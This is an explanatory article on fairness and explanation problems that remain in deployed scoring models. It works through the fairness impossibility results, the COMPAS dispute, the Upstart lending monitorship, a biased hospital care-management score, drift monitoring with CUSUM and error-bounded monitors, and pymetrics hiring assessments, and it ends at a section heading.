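# Managing fairness and explanation problems that remain in deployed AI systems

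## Why some fairness and explanation problems remain after launch

Banks, hospitals, employers, police forces and welfare offices use AI systems to score people, for instance on how likely they are to repay a loan, fall ill or commit fraud. Such a system can make more mistakes about one group than about another, or produce decisions that nobody can properly explain to the person concerned. Developers test for both kinds of problem before launch and fix some of them. Any that remain once the system is in use are called residual problems. Managing them means measuring them, deciding which to correct, and answering to the people they have harmed.

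Suppose a nurse applies online for a loan. A model uses her income, debts and payment history to estimate a 55% chance that she will default. The lender refuses everyone above a threshold of 50%, so it refuses her, although she would have repaid. The model is meant to flag future defaulters, so the nurse is a false positive, someone flagged for a condition they don't have. The false positive rate is the share of good payers whom the lender refuses, and the false negative rate is the share of future defaulters whom it approves. The selection rate is the share of applicants who get the loan. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A disparity is any measured difference between groups in decisions or errors, whether or not it is justified.

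The model is calibrated if its scores match actual default rates, so that about 55 of every 100 people who score 55% go on to default. It is calibrated within groups if this also holds for each group separately, such as women and men.

The nurse still does not know why the lender refused her. An explanation would give her the reason, such as "too many recent credit applications". It is faithful only if it names the factors that actually produced her score. A model's interpretability is how well people can understand the way it gets from her data to 55%. A lender can send out tidy explanations from a model that its own staff cannot interpret.

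### Disparities that arithmetic forces

In general, no score can be calibrated in every group and also err equally in every group, though it seems reasonable to want both. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) sets out three requirements: scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score must be the same across groups for people who have the condition being predicted, and it must also be the same across groups for people who do not have it.

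Calibration can conflict with giving two groups the same average score among people who have a condition and the same average score among people who don't. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who have the condition. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to p. Let x be the average score of people with the condition and y the average score of people without it. Then px + (1−p)y = p. If x and y are the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for both base rates. When the base rates differ, the only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, so the model must give a score of 100% to everyone who has the condition and 0% to everyone else.

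So the three conditions can all hold only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Even with equal base rates, a particular model can still violate them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of human experts.

A parallel result concerns decisions made at a threshold, and it came out of a public quarrel. COMPAS is a tool that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that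 both were right, and that the second fact brings about the first. The link is an identity:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the condition. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the condition whom the system flags, which equals one minus the false negative rate. If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates (FPR) have to differ.

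In this example, two groups of 1,000 loan applicants each have a PPV and TPR of 0.8. To keep the arithmetic simple, the default rates are far higher than a real lender would see.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Would default, refused | 400 | 160 |
| Would repay, refused | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
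| Selection rate | 50% | 80% |

In both groups, 80% of refusals are correct, but a good payer in the first group is four times as likely to be refused as one in the second. The impact ratio, which is the first group's approval rate divided by the second's, is 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63.

The lender can equalise the two groups' false positive rates, but another measure then becomes unequal. If it lowered the first group's rate to 5% and kept PPV at 0.8, it would catch only 20% of that group's defaulters instead of 80%. If it raised the second group's rate to 20%, only half of the people it refused in that group would have defaulted. Chouldechova ran the first of these calculations on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded reoffence within two years. Equal false positive rates at equal PPV would have meant missing around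 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ, for instance by setting a separate threshold for each group. In American lending, separate thresholds by race or sex would conflict with the general ban on using either in a credit model.

The base rates may also be unreliable. They come from an outcome label, the later-known fact used to check a prediction, which in Broward County was a recorded reoffence. Chouldechova pointed out that American police forces clear about 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes. If they catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and it mathematically affects the error rates too.

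### Four kinds of residual problem

Some problems remain because it is mathematically impossible to equalise every fairness measure at once. The system's owner can choose which measure to equalise, but further testing will not remove the need to choose.

Other problems exist from the start but go unnoticed because a group is small or its records are poor. If the test data contain 40 people from a small group who do not have the condition being tested for, and the system wrongly flags four of them, the measured false positive rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 4% to 23%. Records often do not state people's ethnicity, so testers have to estimate it from a proxy such as surname and postcode. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), a law firm's report on an online lender, leaves out American Indian, Alaskan Native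 and multiracial applicants because estimates for those groups were too unreliable. As the same report describes, a lender also learns only whether its borrowers repaid, not whether the people it refused would have, so it cannot tell which refusals were mistakes.

Poor interpretability also makes some fairness problems hard to detect. The law firm could test whether any single input to the lender's model stood in for race, but it could not test the combinations of inputs that the model forms internally, and some of those might stand in for race.

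Some problems arise only after launch, because the people, data or outcomes change (called drift) or because the owner uses the model for something new. The lender Upstart supplies one model to many banks and investors. Each has its own approval cut-offs and applicants, so a disparity can be small at one bank and large at another.

Owners accept other problems that they know about and could reduce, because reducing them would lower accuracy or require more money or time. For example, a lender may keep a model because it predicts slightly better, even though its staff cannot interpret it.

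That last kind is easy to pass off as mathematically necessary, which is the main objection to calling any disparity unavoidable. When PPV and TPR are equal across groups with different base rates, the identity forces a gap in false positive rates, but it does not fix the size of that gap. Raising PPV in the worked example from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the false positive rates from 20% and 5% to about 9% and 2%. The ratio is still four to one, but the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to under seven. The theorem means that some disparity must remain, but an owner who cites it still has to show that the disparity can't be made smaller.

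### Many models, equally accurate

The objection is stronger because of model multiplicity, which means that for a given dataset there are usually many models with nearly the same overall accuracy that disagree about individuals. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) gives the example of two models that are each right about 80% of people but wrong about different people, so one produces a larger disparity than the other. Multiplicity exists whenever a model falls short of the best accuracy that the data allow, which in practice is nearly always. A developer who trained only one model would need luck to get the least discriminatory of the equally accurate ones. Finding that model is hard, but according to the paper, a developer who makes some effort is almost certain to find one that is somewhat less discriminatory than the current model.

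Explanations vary along with predictions. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes predictive multiplicity, where similar models give one person different answers, from explanation multiplicity, where several accounts of the same case look equally plausible. One model might refuse the nurse for her short credit history and another for her debts. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical imaging, notes that developers commonly deploy a single model without considering equally valid ones that would give some patients a different result.

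How much improvement is possible in a given case has to be measured. "Almost certain" applies only to finding some improvement, which may be slight. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) found that even a large number of equally good models can make mostly the same predictions. In that study, using a much larger set of outcome labels, recorded after prisoners' release, improved prediction and reduced the disparities in error rates, so better data is sometimes the better remedy.

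American law gave lenders a reason to search for less discriminatory models. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be unlawful even if no one intended to discriminate. A court first asks whether the practice disadvantages a protected group, meaning people who share a trait, such as sex or ethnicity, that the law protects from discrimination. It then asks whether the practice serves a legitimate business need, and finally whether a less discriminatory alternative would also serve that need. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) connects this last step to multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models for the same task, because those with smaller disparities appear to be such alternatives. It is harder to decide what to do when the alternative is almost as accurate.

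### Upstart and its monitor

Upstart's model uses unconventional data, including where a borrower studied, to approve and price personal loans. In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that applicants who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed the finding. That December, Upstart agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, that Relman Colfax would test the model as an independent monitor.

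The firm found no evidence that any single input was acting as a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. But Black applicants were approved at less than 90% of the rate for white applicants, the level at which the firm began to look for alternatives. In a statement reported by National Mortgage News (*Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*), Upstart called such disparities "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities".

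To find alternatives, the monitor retrained the model many times with different inputs and training settings. It judged each version on Upstart's error score, where lower is better. Upstart calculates that score by splitting past borrowers into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each part has been used for testing. The average of the five results had a standard error of 10 points, meaning that on a fresh set of similar borrowers it would fall within 10 points of the reported figure about 68% of the time. The monitor called this range the "Uncertainty Interval". It reasoned that Upstart had accepted any performance within the interval by launching the model, so an alternative with an average in that range would serve the business equally well.

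One candidate, Model 2, scored 4.8 points worse than the existing model and narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. Another, Model 4, brought every tested group to 0.90 or above but scored 15.3 points worse, and the monitor did not recommend it. The monitor, Relman Colfax, estimated that accepted loans, which earn Upstart its fees, would rise by 3.7% under Model 2 and 10.5% under Model 4, while the expected profit of the banks and investors behind the loans would fall by 3.6% and 12.2%. The firm made those estimates by treating the existing model's predictions as correct, but its tests suggested that the model overpredicted default.

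Upstart objected to the comparison. The company measures the difference between two models tested on the same borrowers. A batch of borrowers who are hard to predict is hard for both models, so most of the random variation cancels out, and a loss of 4.8 points can be real and repeatable even though each model's average varies by 10. Upstart added that, unlike a bank, it depends on capital from lenders and investors who care a great deal about accuracy, and that its business is selling the most accurate predictions possible.

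The monitor answered that a real difference can still be too small to matter. It trained a baseline and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. On held-back loans from the same years, the alternative was 8.9 points worse than the baseline. On loans from early 2019, it was 0.4 points worse overall and beat the baseline on two of five subsets. This evidence is only suggestive, because the test used a simplified model and later data had been used in choosing the alternative's inputs, as the monitor acknowledged. Separately, Model 2 predicted default as well as the existing model did, but this comparison left out the risk of early repayment, which Upstart also forecasts.

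Upstart seems to have the better statistical argument. The monitor's interval reflects how precise the test was, not how much loss a business can bear. With 15 test parts instead of five, the monitor put the interval at nearer 5 points, and Model 2 only just fits inside that. But Upstart's rule has a worse defect if the aim is to reduce disparities. Developers tune the existing model to do well on the chosen error score, so an alternative will usually do a little worse on it, and a lender that insists on an equal score will rarely switch. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) warns that even elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing". A third approach avoids both defects, and the monitor reports that some lenders already use it. They set the tolerable loss in advance, for example at 5% of a performance measure, using the same threshold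 that would prompt them to rebuild a model for ordinary business reasons.

Upstart did not put Model 2 into service because it had updated its own model before the analysis was finished. By the final report, in March 2024, the company had adopted nearly everything else the monitor recommended, including the 0.90 trigger. It had also developed its own search method, in which a second model tests the first for disparities and feeds back corrections. Citing operating costs, it planned to use this method against disparate impact only when the ratio fell below 0.80, and to use a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. The monitor did not check how well the new method worked. The parties still disagreed about how much accuracy a lender must give up, and Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

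Courts might no longer rule on disparate-impact claims under federal credit law. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the "effects test" from the federal credit discrimination rules, which it writes. CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* says the underlying statute does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on 21 July, and in October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn it (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). California, Massachusetts and New Jersey keep strict rules of their own, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block New Jersey's rule, arguing that a disparate-impact rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026,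 *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). For a national lender, whether a known disparity is a legal problem or a business decision may therefore depend on where the applicant lives.

### Four tasks for a system in use

Whatever the law requires, someone has to look after the system while it runs, and this involves four tasks. Monitoring is repeated measurement with a rule for when to act, such as Upstart's test before each model update and its trigger at 0.90. Detection means finding failures that routine figures miss, in groups too small to measure or in people whose outcomes nobody records, and working out what caused them. Correction changes the model, the threshold or the procedure around it. The effects of each correction must also be measured, because a change that helps one group can hurt another. The monitor in the Upstart case ruled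 out any alternative that created a significant new disparity for another group. Response is what the owner owes the people affected, which may be a faithful explanation or a remedy such as a new decision, repayment or compensation. The monitor's recommendations on disparities covered later versions of Upstart's model and did not call for reconsidering applicants whom earlier versions had refused.

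## Hospital risk models: watching for disparities that appear over time

Hospitals use risk models to decide which patients to give extra nursing, warn before an operation or consider for palliative care. Changes in patients, treatments or record-keeping may create a disparity long after launch. A disparity can also exist from the first day but stay hidden because the hospital checks the score against the wrong outcome, as happened in the best-known hospital case.

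### A score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give patients with complex needs a dedicated nursing team and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial algorithms to help choose who gets them. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined one widely used tool at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

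The algorithm used one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not race, to predict total medical spending in the next year. Spending seemed a reasonable proxy for illness because sicker people usually need more care. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, spending was on average $1,801 a year lower for Black patients than for white patients, so a model that predicted spending accurately was bound to underestimate how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues pointed to other likely causes of the gap, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

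The researchers could show this because they had the algorithm's inputs and scores as well as the patients' later records. They compared spending and health between Black and white patients with the same score. The score was well calibrated for spending in both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But the score was not well calibrated for health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The score would have passed an audit that checked it only against spending, the label it was built to predict.

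A check on selection rates would also have missed the disparity. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. But they were sicker than even that higher rate reflected. To estimate the shortfall, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, one at a time, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

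Real models trained on the same hospital's data changed the figure less. The researchers trained one new model to predict cost and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the cost model's top 3% and 26.7% of the illness model's. However, the illness model's top group accounted for only 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the cost model's, which matters because the programme is partly meant to save money. Doctors, who made the final enrolment decisions, corrected little of the bias. The patients they enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if they had picked at random from each score band and 26.9% if they had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

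The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a version that used the same data and training process but predicted a combined index of health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. This experiment used past records, so the reduction is not evidence that any patient received different care.

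The company and the researchers planned to build better labels into a later version. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker wrote to the heads of major insurers about the findings. More than four years later, in written testimony to the US Senate titled *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) said those letters had "a great impact" but that "many of the biased algorithms we studied remain in use today".

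Other hospitals may not need such a large study to spot a bad label. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a test that compares possible labels on a small sample. With a racially balanced sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, the test could identify the least biased of three labels (total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions). A hospital would still have to think of alternative labels and have the data to test them.

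### Gaps that opened after training

A model can become less fair over time even if its label is sound. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) call this fairness drift in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They studied 1,739,666 operations at US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals from 2013 to 2023. Using the 2013 cases, they trained three random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The design followed a risk calculator that the American College of Surgeons has offered to doctors and patients for over ten years, but these models were built for research and never used to advise anyone.

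From 2014, the researchers measured each model every quarter, comparing Black with white patients and women with men. They ran two versions of each model. One stayed as it was in 2013. For the other, software monitored calibration across all patients together and, when it got worse, used recent cases to adjust the scores. The software made two adjustments for the mortality model, four for pneumonia and six for readmission. Each was a recalibration, which converts old scores into new ones without changing how the model weighs a patient's data.

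In 2013, the models' false positive rates were already between 9 and 13 percentage points lower for women than for men. Their false negative rates were higher for women, by 14 points for readmission and 18 for pneumonia. Women had fewer complications, so fewer of them scored above a threshold set for everyone, which tends to reduce false positives and increase false negatives. Davis and colleagues were mainly interested in whether such gaps changed.

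| Gap | Without updates | Effect of updating |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission, women and men, accuracy | Widened | Returned to near its 2013 size |
| Mortality, women and men, accuracy | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia, women and men, accuracy | Widened | No clear effect |
| Pneumonia, Black and white patients, accuracy | Widened | Both groups improved, gap remained |
| Readmission, Black and white patients, accuracy | Stable | No clear effect |
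| Pneumonia, women and men, calibration | Narrowed | Larger gap than without updates |

The pneumonia model shows why a gap between groups is hard to interpret alone. Without updates, the calibration gap between women and men narrowed because predictions for men got worse while those for women held steady. Recalibration then improved predictions for men more than for women, leaving a larger gap than in the model without updates. A hospital that looked only at the gap would have chosen the worse model, so it also needs to track each group's own figures.

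Davis and colleagues think the size of the groups explains the uneven benefit, since 91% of the operations were on men. Suppose a model gives some patients a 10% risk, but only 6% of the men and 9% of the women now develop the complication. If nine in ten of these patients are men, the combined rate is 6.3%, and recalibrating for the whole population lowers everyone's score to 6.3%. The error then falls from 4 percentage points to 0.3 for men but rises from 1 to 2.7 for women.

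The study was exploratory and made many comparisons without formally correcting for their number, although it used a strict cut-off (p < 0.01) to limit chance findings. Its patients were veterans, who are older and far more often male than other surgical patients. The results can't be used to predict how often updating will help at another hospital. They do show that a hospital can improve a model overall and still leave a disparity in place or even enlarge it.

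### Choosing the measure and waiting for the outcome

The right measure to monitor depends on how a mistake affects the patient. If a score prompts an offer of palliative care, missing someone is the serious mistake, so the false negative rate matters most. If the score leads to unnecessary interventions, false positives matter more. Either error rate can change without changing overall accuracy.

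*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines the VA's Care Assessment Needs score, which ranks more than five million veterans by their risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. Several VA offices treat veterans at or above the 90th percentile as high-risk. Between the scores of December 2016 and those of December 2020, the share of flagged veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers put the increase in false positives at 18,288 people. Yet the published rates of correct flags and correct non-flags add up to 89.87% in both years, so a dashboard that tracked only accuracy would have shown no change.

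The cause was partly that the score is a percentile, so a cut-off at the 90th flags about a tenth of veterans however many are hospitalised or die. The proportion who were hospitalised or died within 90 days fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, mostly after the pandemic began, so more of the flagged veterans had neither outcome. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift before the pandemic. Their article does not break these changes down by race or sex, so it does not show whether the extra errors affected some groups more than others.

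Hospitals also have to wait to measure error rates. If a model predicts outcomes over the next 90 days, the outcomes for patients scored in December aren't all known until March. If a hospital wants a quarter's worth of cases before it compares error rates between groups, it may not detect a disparity that begins in January until the summer.

While a hospital waits for outcomes, it can monitor measures that don't depend on them, such as each group's selection rate and the model's input data. In the VA score, 19 inputs had shifted markedly by 2020, including telehealth use, office visits and laboratory results. Such shifts justify a closer look, but they do not show which errors have changed. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs they suspected, the drift was no smaller.

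Treatment can distort the labels too. If the model flags a patient and a nurse's help keeps that patient out of hospital, the flag is recorded as a false positive. A programme that works better for one group could then make the model look less accurate for that group. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind before they used patients' later health to judge the care-management score. A hospital that monitors a score for years would have to repeat such checks, because the care it gives to flagged patients may change.

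### Small groups and repeated tests

Even a national health system has few cases once its data are split by group and quarter. The veterans' surgical data for 2014 to 2023 contain about 3,700 operations on women per quarter. At the overall death rate of 1%, that would be about 37 deaths, but the actual number is lower because women died less often than men. American Indian and Alaska Native patients had about 290 operations and three deaths per quarter, so one missed death changes the group's false negative rate by 33 percentage points. Davis and colleagues excluded every racial group except Black and white patients for this reason.

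A hospital can pool data from several quarters, which gives steadier figures but delays any warning. It can also pull a small group's estimate towards an expected value. Suppose the expected false positive rate is 10% and the hospital gives it the weight of 20 patients. If the model wrongly flags two of the first five patients, the smoothed rate is (2 + 0.10 × 20) / (5 + 20), or 16%, instead of 40%. Smoothing prevents alarms over a handful of people, but it also delays detection of a real disparity in a small group.

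Testing too often creates the opposite risk, false alarms. If a weekly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or 93%. Testing more measures raises the chance further. The surgical study had three models, two pairs of groups and nine performance measures, which makes 54 gaps to test. Testing each gap every quarter at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm about every other quarter. Staff who investigate several false alarms and find nothing may stop investigating.

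### Adding up small gaps

Raising the alarm level reduces false alarms, but then a moderate disparity can last for months without triggering one. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard way round this. It adds up the amount by which each reading exceeds an allowance:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the gap in week t, k is the gap the hospital will tolerate, and S(t) is the running sum, which starts at zero. The alarm sounds when S(t) passes a chosen level. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long run of good weeks doesn't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm.

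In one example, the weekly gaps between two groups' false positive rates are 2, 5, 6, 5 and 7 percentage points, k is 3, and the alarm triggers above 10.

| Week | Gap | Gap minus 3 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 4 | 11 |

The alarm goes off in week five. A rule that requires a single gap above 8 points would never trigger during this period, although the gap exceeded the tolerated level four weeks in a row.

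The result depends heavily on the two settings. With a steady gap of 5 points, the sum grows by 2 a week and passes 10 in week six, but with a steady gap of 3 it never grows. A single outlying reading of 14 would set off the alarm immediately. Replaying past data from a period when the model was working well shows how often particular settings would have caused false alarms.

Whether x(t) has a sign also matters. Suppose each group has 100 patients a week without the complication, and the model wrongly flags 10% of such patients in both groups. The true gap is zero, but if the monitor ignores which group's rate is higher, chance alone makes the two weekly rates differ by about 3.4 points on average. That exceeds the allowance of 3, so the sum would tend to rise and eventually trigger a false alarm. If the monitor keeps the sign of the difference, chance differences largely cancel out, but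 it then needs a second sum to detect gaps in the other direction.

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) monitor on gaps in selection rates. The tolerated gap was 11 points (a conventional limit of 10 plus a slack of 1), and the alarm sounded once the accumulated excess passed 10. Narla first corrected 21 models for disparities, then simulated a drift in which each model's gap moved 60% of the way back to its original size. The monitor flagged nine models almost immediately because the correction had never brought them within the limit. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of drift and never flagged the remaining seven. Since Narla chose the size and shape of the drift, the test shows that the method works as designed but not how well it would work on a real hospital's data.

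### Monitors with error bounds

A CUSUM tells staff that something has probably changed but not how large the disparity is. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors that give a range for the true value after every new decision, together with a guaranteed probability of being right. The guarantee comes in two strengths. If δ is the accepted chance of error, a pointwise monitor satisfies

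for every time t: P(the true value is in the range at t) ≥ 1 − δ

and a uniform monitor satisfies

P(the true value is in the range at every time t) ≥ 1 − δ.

With δ = 5%, a pointwise monitor has at most a 5% chance of being wrong on any given day. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, note that if it runs forever it will almost surely be wrong at some point. The uniform monitor has at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, so it suits a hospital that checks continually and acts the first time the whole range lies beyond a limit. Its range is wider than the pointwise monitor's, so it needs more patients before it can confirm a disparity.

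Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on textbook examples of bank lending and college admissions, where each update took less than a millisecond. The guarantee depends on assumptions that hospitals may not meet, including that the system's underlying probabilities, though unknown, do not change. If a pandemic changes who comes into hospital, a range calculated from the full history no longer describes the present. An average over a long record also reacts slowly. After 10,000 decisions, one more can move a selection rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. Cano and colleagues prove that without any assumption about how a system may change, no monitor can establish that it is fair in the long run. A system might favour one outcome for any length of time and then switch, with no sign of the change in the earlier data.

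Software for running such checks has become easier to use. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets users write an alarm rule almost as it would appear in a textbook, for example that the difference between two groups' true positive rates must not exceed a set limit. Users can restrict the rule to a recent time window and smooth estimates for small groups towards an expected value. Live plots mark each violation in red. A rule for COMPAS, the American reoffending risk score, shrank from 30 lines of code to 13.

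The developers also ran FairMon on content moderation decisions in the Google Play Store in December 2025. The automation rate stayed above 90% all month for Italian and English content, but for German it often fell below 80% and rose close to 100% at weekends. A monthly average would hide that weekly pattern. But FairMon's rules compare an estimate with a fixed limit, so the user has to control false alarms by choosing a suitable window and smoothing. Narla describes a commercial alternative, Amazon's SageMaker Clarify, which issues an alert when the confidence interval for a scheduled window falls outside an allowed range. It tests each window separately, so small excesses in successive windows would not accumulate as they do in a CUSUM.

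A hospital can use a CUSUM to detect a persistent change, and a uniform range computed from data gathered since the last known change to help staff judge whether the gap is large enough to justify altering the model.

### Recalibration, retraining and separate thresholds

Once a hospital has confirmed a gap, recalibration is usually the easiest correction. It suits small, frequent shifts, according to Kolla and colleagues, and needs relatively few new cases. But the usual methods keep patients in the same order. Recalibration therefore changes who is flagged if the hospital flags everyone above a 10% risk, because scores move across the line, but not if it flags the top tenth of patients, as with the VA score. Recalibrating each group separately can change the order between groups, but the hospital then has to use race or sex when it calculates the score, and it needs enough cases in every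 group to recalibrate reliably.

Retraining changes how the model weighs a patient's data, so it can respond to a lasting shift such as the growth of telehealth. It needs many more labelled cases than recalibration, and the hospital must then repeat its fairness tests because it is in effect launching a new model. The training period also matters. Complication rates among the surgical patients were abnormal in 2020, so a model retrained on that year alone might fit the following years badly. Neither recalibration nor retraining helps when the label is wrong. If the hospital in the 2019 study had used either one to update its score with fresh spending data, the score would have predicted spending better, but spending would still have been the wrong label.

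Separate thresholds change the score at which each group qualifies without changing the model. Narla tested a common tool for this, Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, set to equalise selection rates, in eight evaluations in fields including criminal justice, lending, education and health. Narla counted each model on each dataset as one case. The gap in selection rates between the most and least selected groups shrank in 9 of the 14 cases where it began above 20 percentage points, but grew in 3 of the 4 where it began below 5. On farm loans, one model's gap grew from 0.9 points to 3.1.

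Most of the failures at the high end came from how the gap was measured. The COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these small groups determined the size of the gap. When Narla counted only groups of at least 30 people, 13 of the 14 cases improved. The last one improved when the tool chose thresholds on records that the model had not seen in training. The same precaution reversed a failure in the health evaluation, which used survey data with race as the protected trait. A random forest's gap rose from 8.9 points to 25.3 when thresholds were chosen on the training records, but fell from 8.6 to 3.7 when they were chosen on held-back records.

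Narla's results support measuring the gap on adequately sized groups, leaving near-equal rates alone, choosing thresholds on fresh data and checking the result before using it, in that order. They are weaker evidence of how often the method succeeds, because two of the eight evaluations used the same dataset and none used clinical records. The tool also changed the models' objective by giving equal weight to accuracy among people with and without the outcome, so the loss of 7 to 13 points of accuracy in the health evaluation can't be attributed to fairness alone.

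A model can also flag groups at equal rates and still give bad results. One model of consumer loans had flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the correction the ratio was almost one, because the model now flagged about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4%. The true default rate was 20%.

In medicine, the bigger question is whether selection rates should be equal at all. In the care-management programme, equal rates would have cut Black patients' share of the automatic places from 17.7% to about 12%, even though they were sicker. Thresholds that equalise false negative rates would fit the programme's purpose better, if the hospital defines a missed case by illness rather than cost.

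### Who does this in practice

Hospital organisations already update their models, but not necessarily to keep them fair. Twice a year, the American College of Surgeons retrains the model it uses to compare hospitals' quality. It has also repeatedly updated its public risk calculator, recently with a new learning algorithm. Davis and colleagues report that the College has not used fairness to decide when to update these models or how to evaluate the updates. Doing so would require little new data, since the College must already collect outcomes to retrain. But the College would have to decide which gaps matter and how much overall performance to give up to narrow them.

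In Senate testimony, Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes such as Medicare pay only for algorithms that have passed a test on independent data, overall and in each protected group, and that developers be barred from describing a prediction of cost as a prediction of "health needs". The test would require only the algorithm's predictions, so developers could keep their methods secret. Dandelion Health, a company that Obermeyer co-founded, offers such tests free of charge. Each test is a one-time audit, so a hospital would have to repeat it on recent patients to detect drift.

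## Hiring assessments: how a system can pass an audit and still disadvantage a group

An audit can miss a disparity that already exists if the auditor pools decisions that should be analyzed separately. In the best-documented case, a vendor built hiring screening models for many employers. Its overall figures looked acceptable, but Black and Asian applicants fared markedly worse when applying for particular jobs.

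### Scoring applicants from games

The vendor pymetrics assessed job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes 16 games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning. Applicants played 12 or 16 of them, and 12 were the same for every job. The company stored the results for 330 days. Someone who applied for a second job in that time did not play again, and the second job's model scored the stored results.

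For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the client's employees from other people. The positive examples were at least 50 current employees in the role, and the negative examples were random profiles from the pymetrics database. Employers influenced the model mainly by choosing which employees to include. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants for a position. The average position drew 2,404 applications, too many for staff to read, so applicants without a recommendation were very unlikely to be considered further.

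A model that imitates a firm's current staff may favour whichever groups already work there, if people from different groups tend to play the assessment games differently. pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before use. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that training constrained them to avoid adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group. This constraint rules out models whose selection rates differ too much between groups, even if they fit the employees' results better. But it controls the rates only among people in the company's data, and later applicants may differ from them.

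In 2023 the company's researchers published selection rates across all its clients. No group's rate was low enough to prompt scrutiny under American employment law.

### The four-fifths rule

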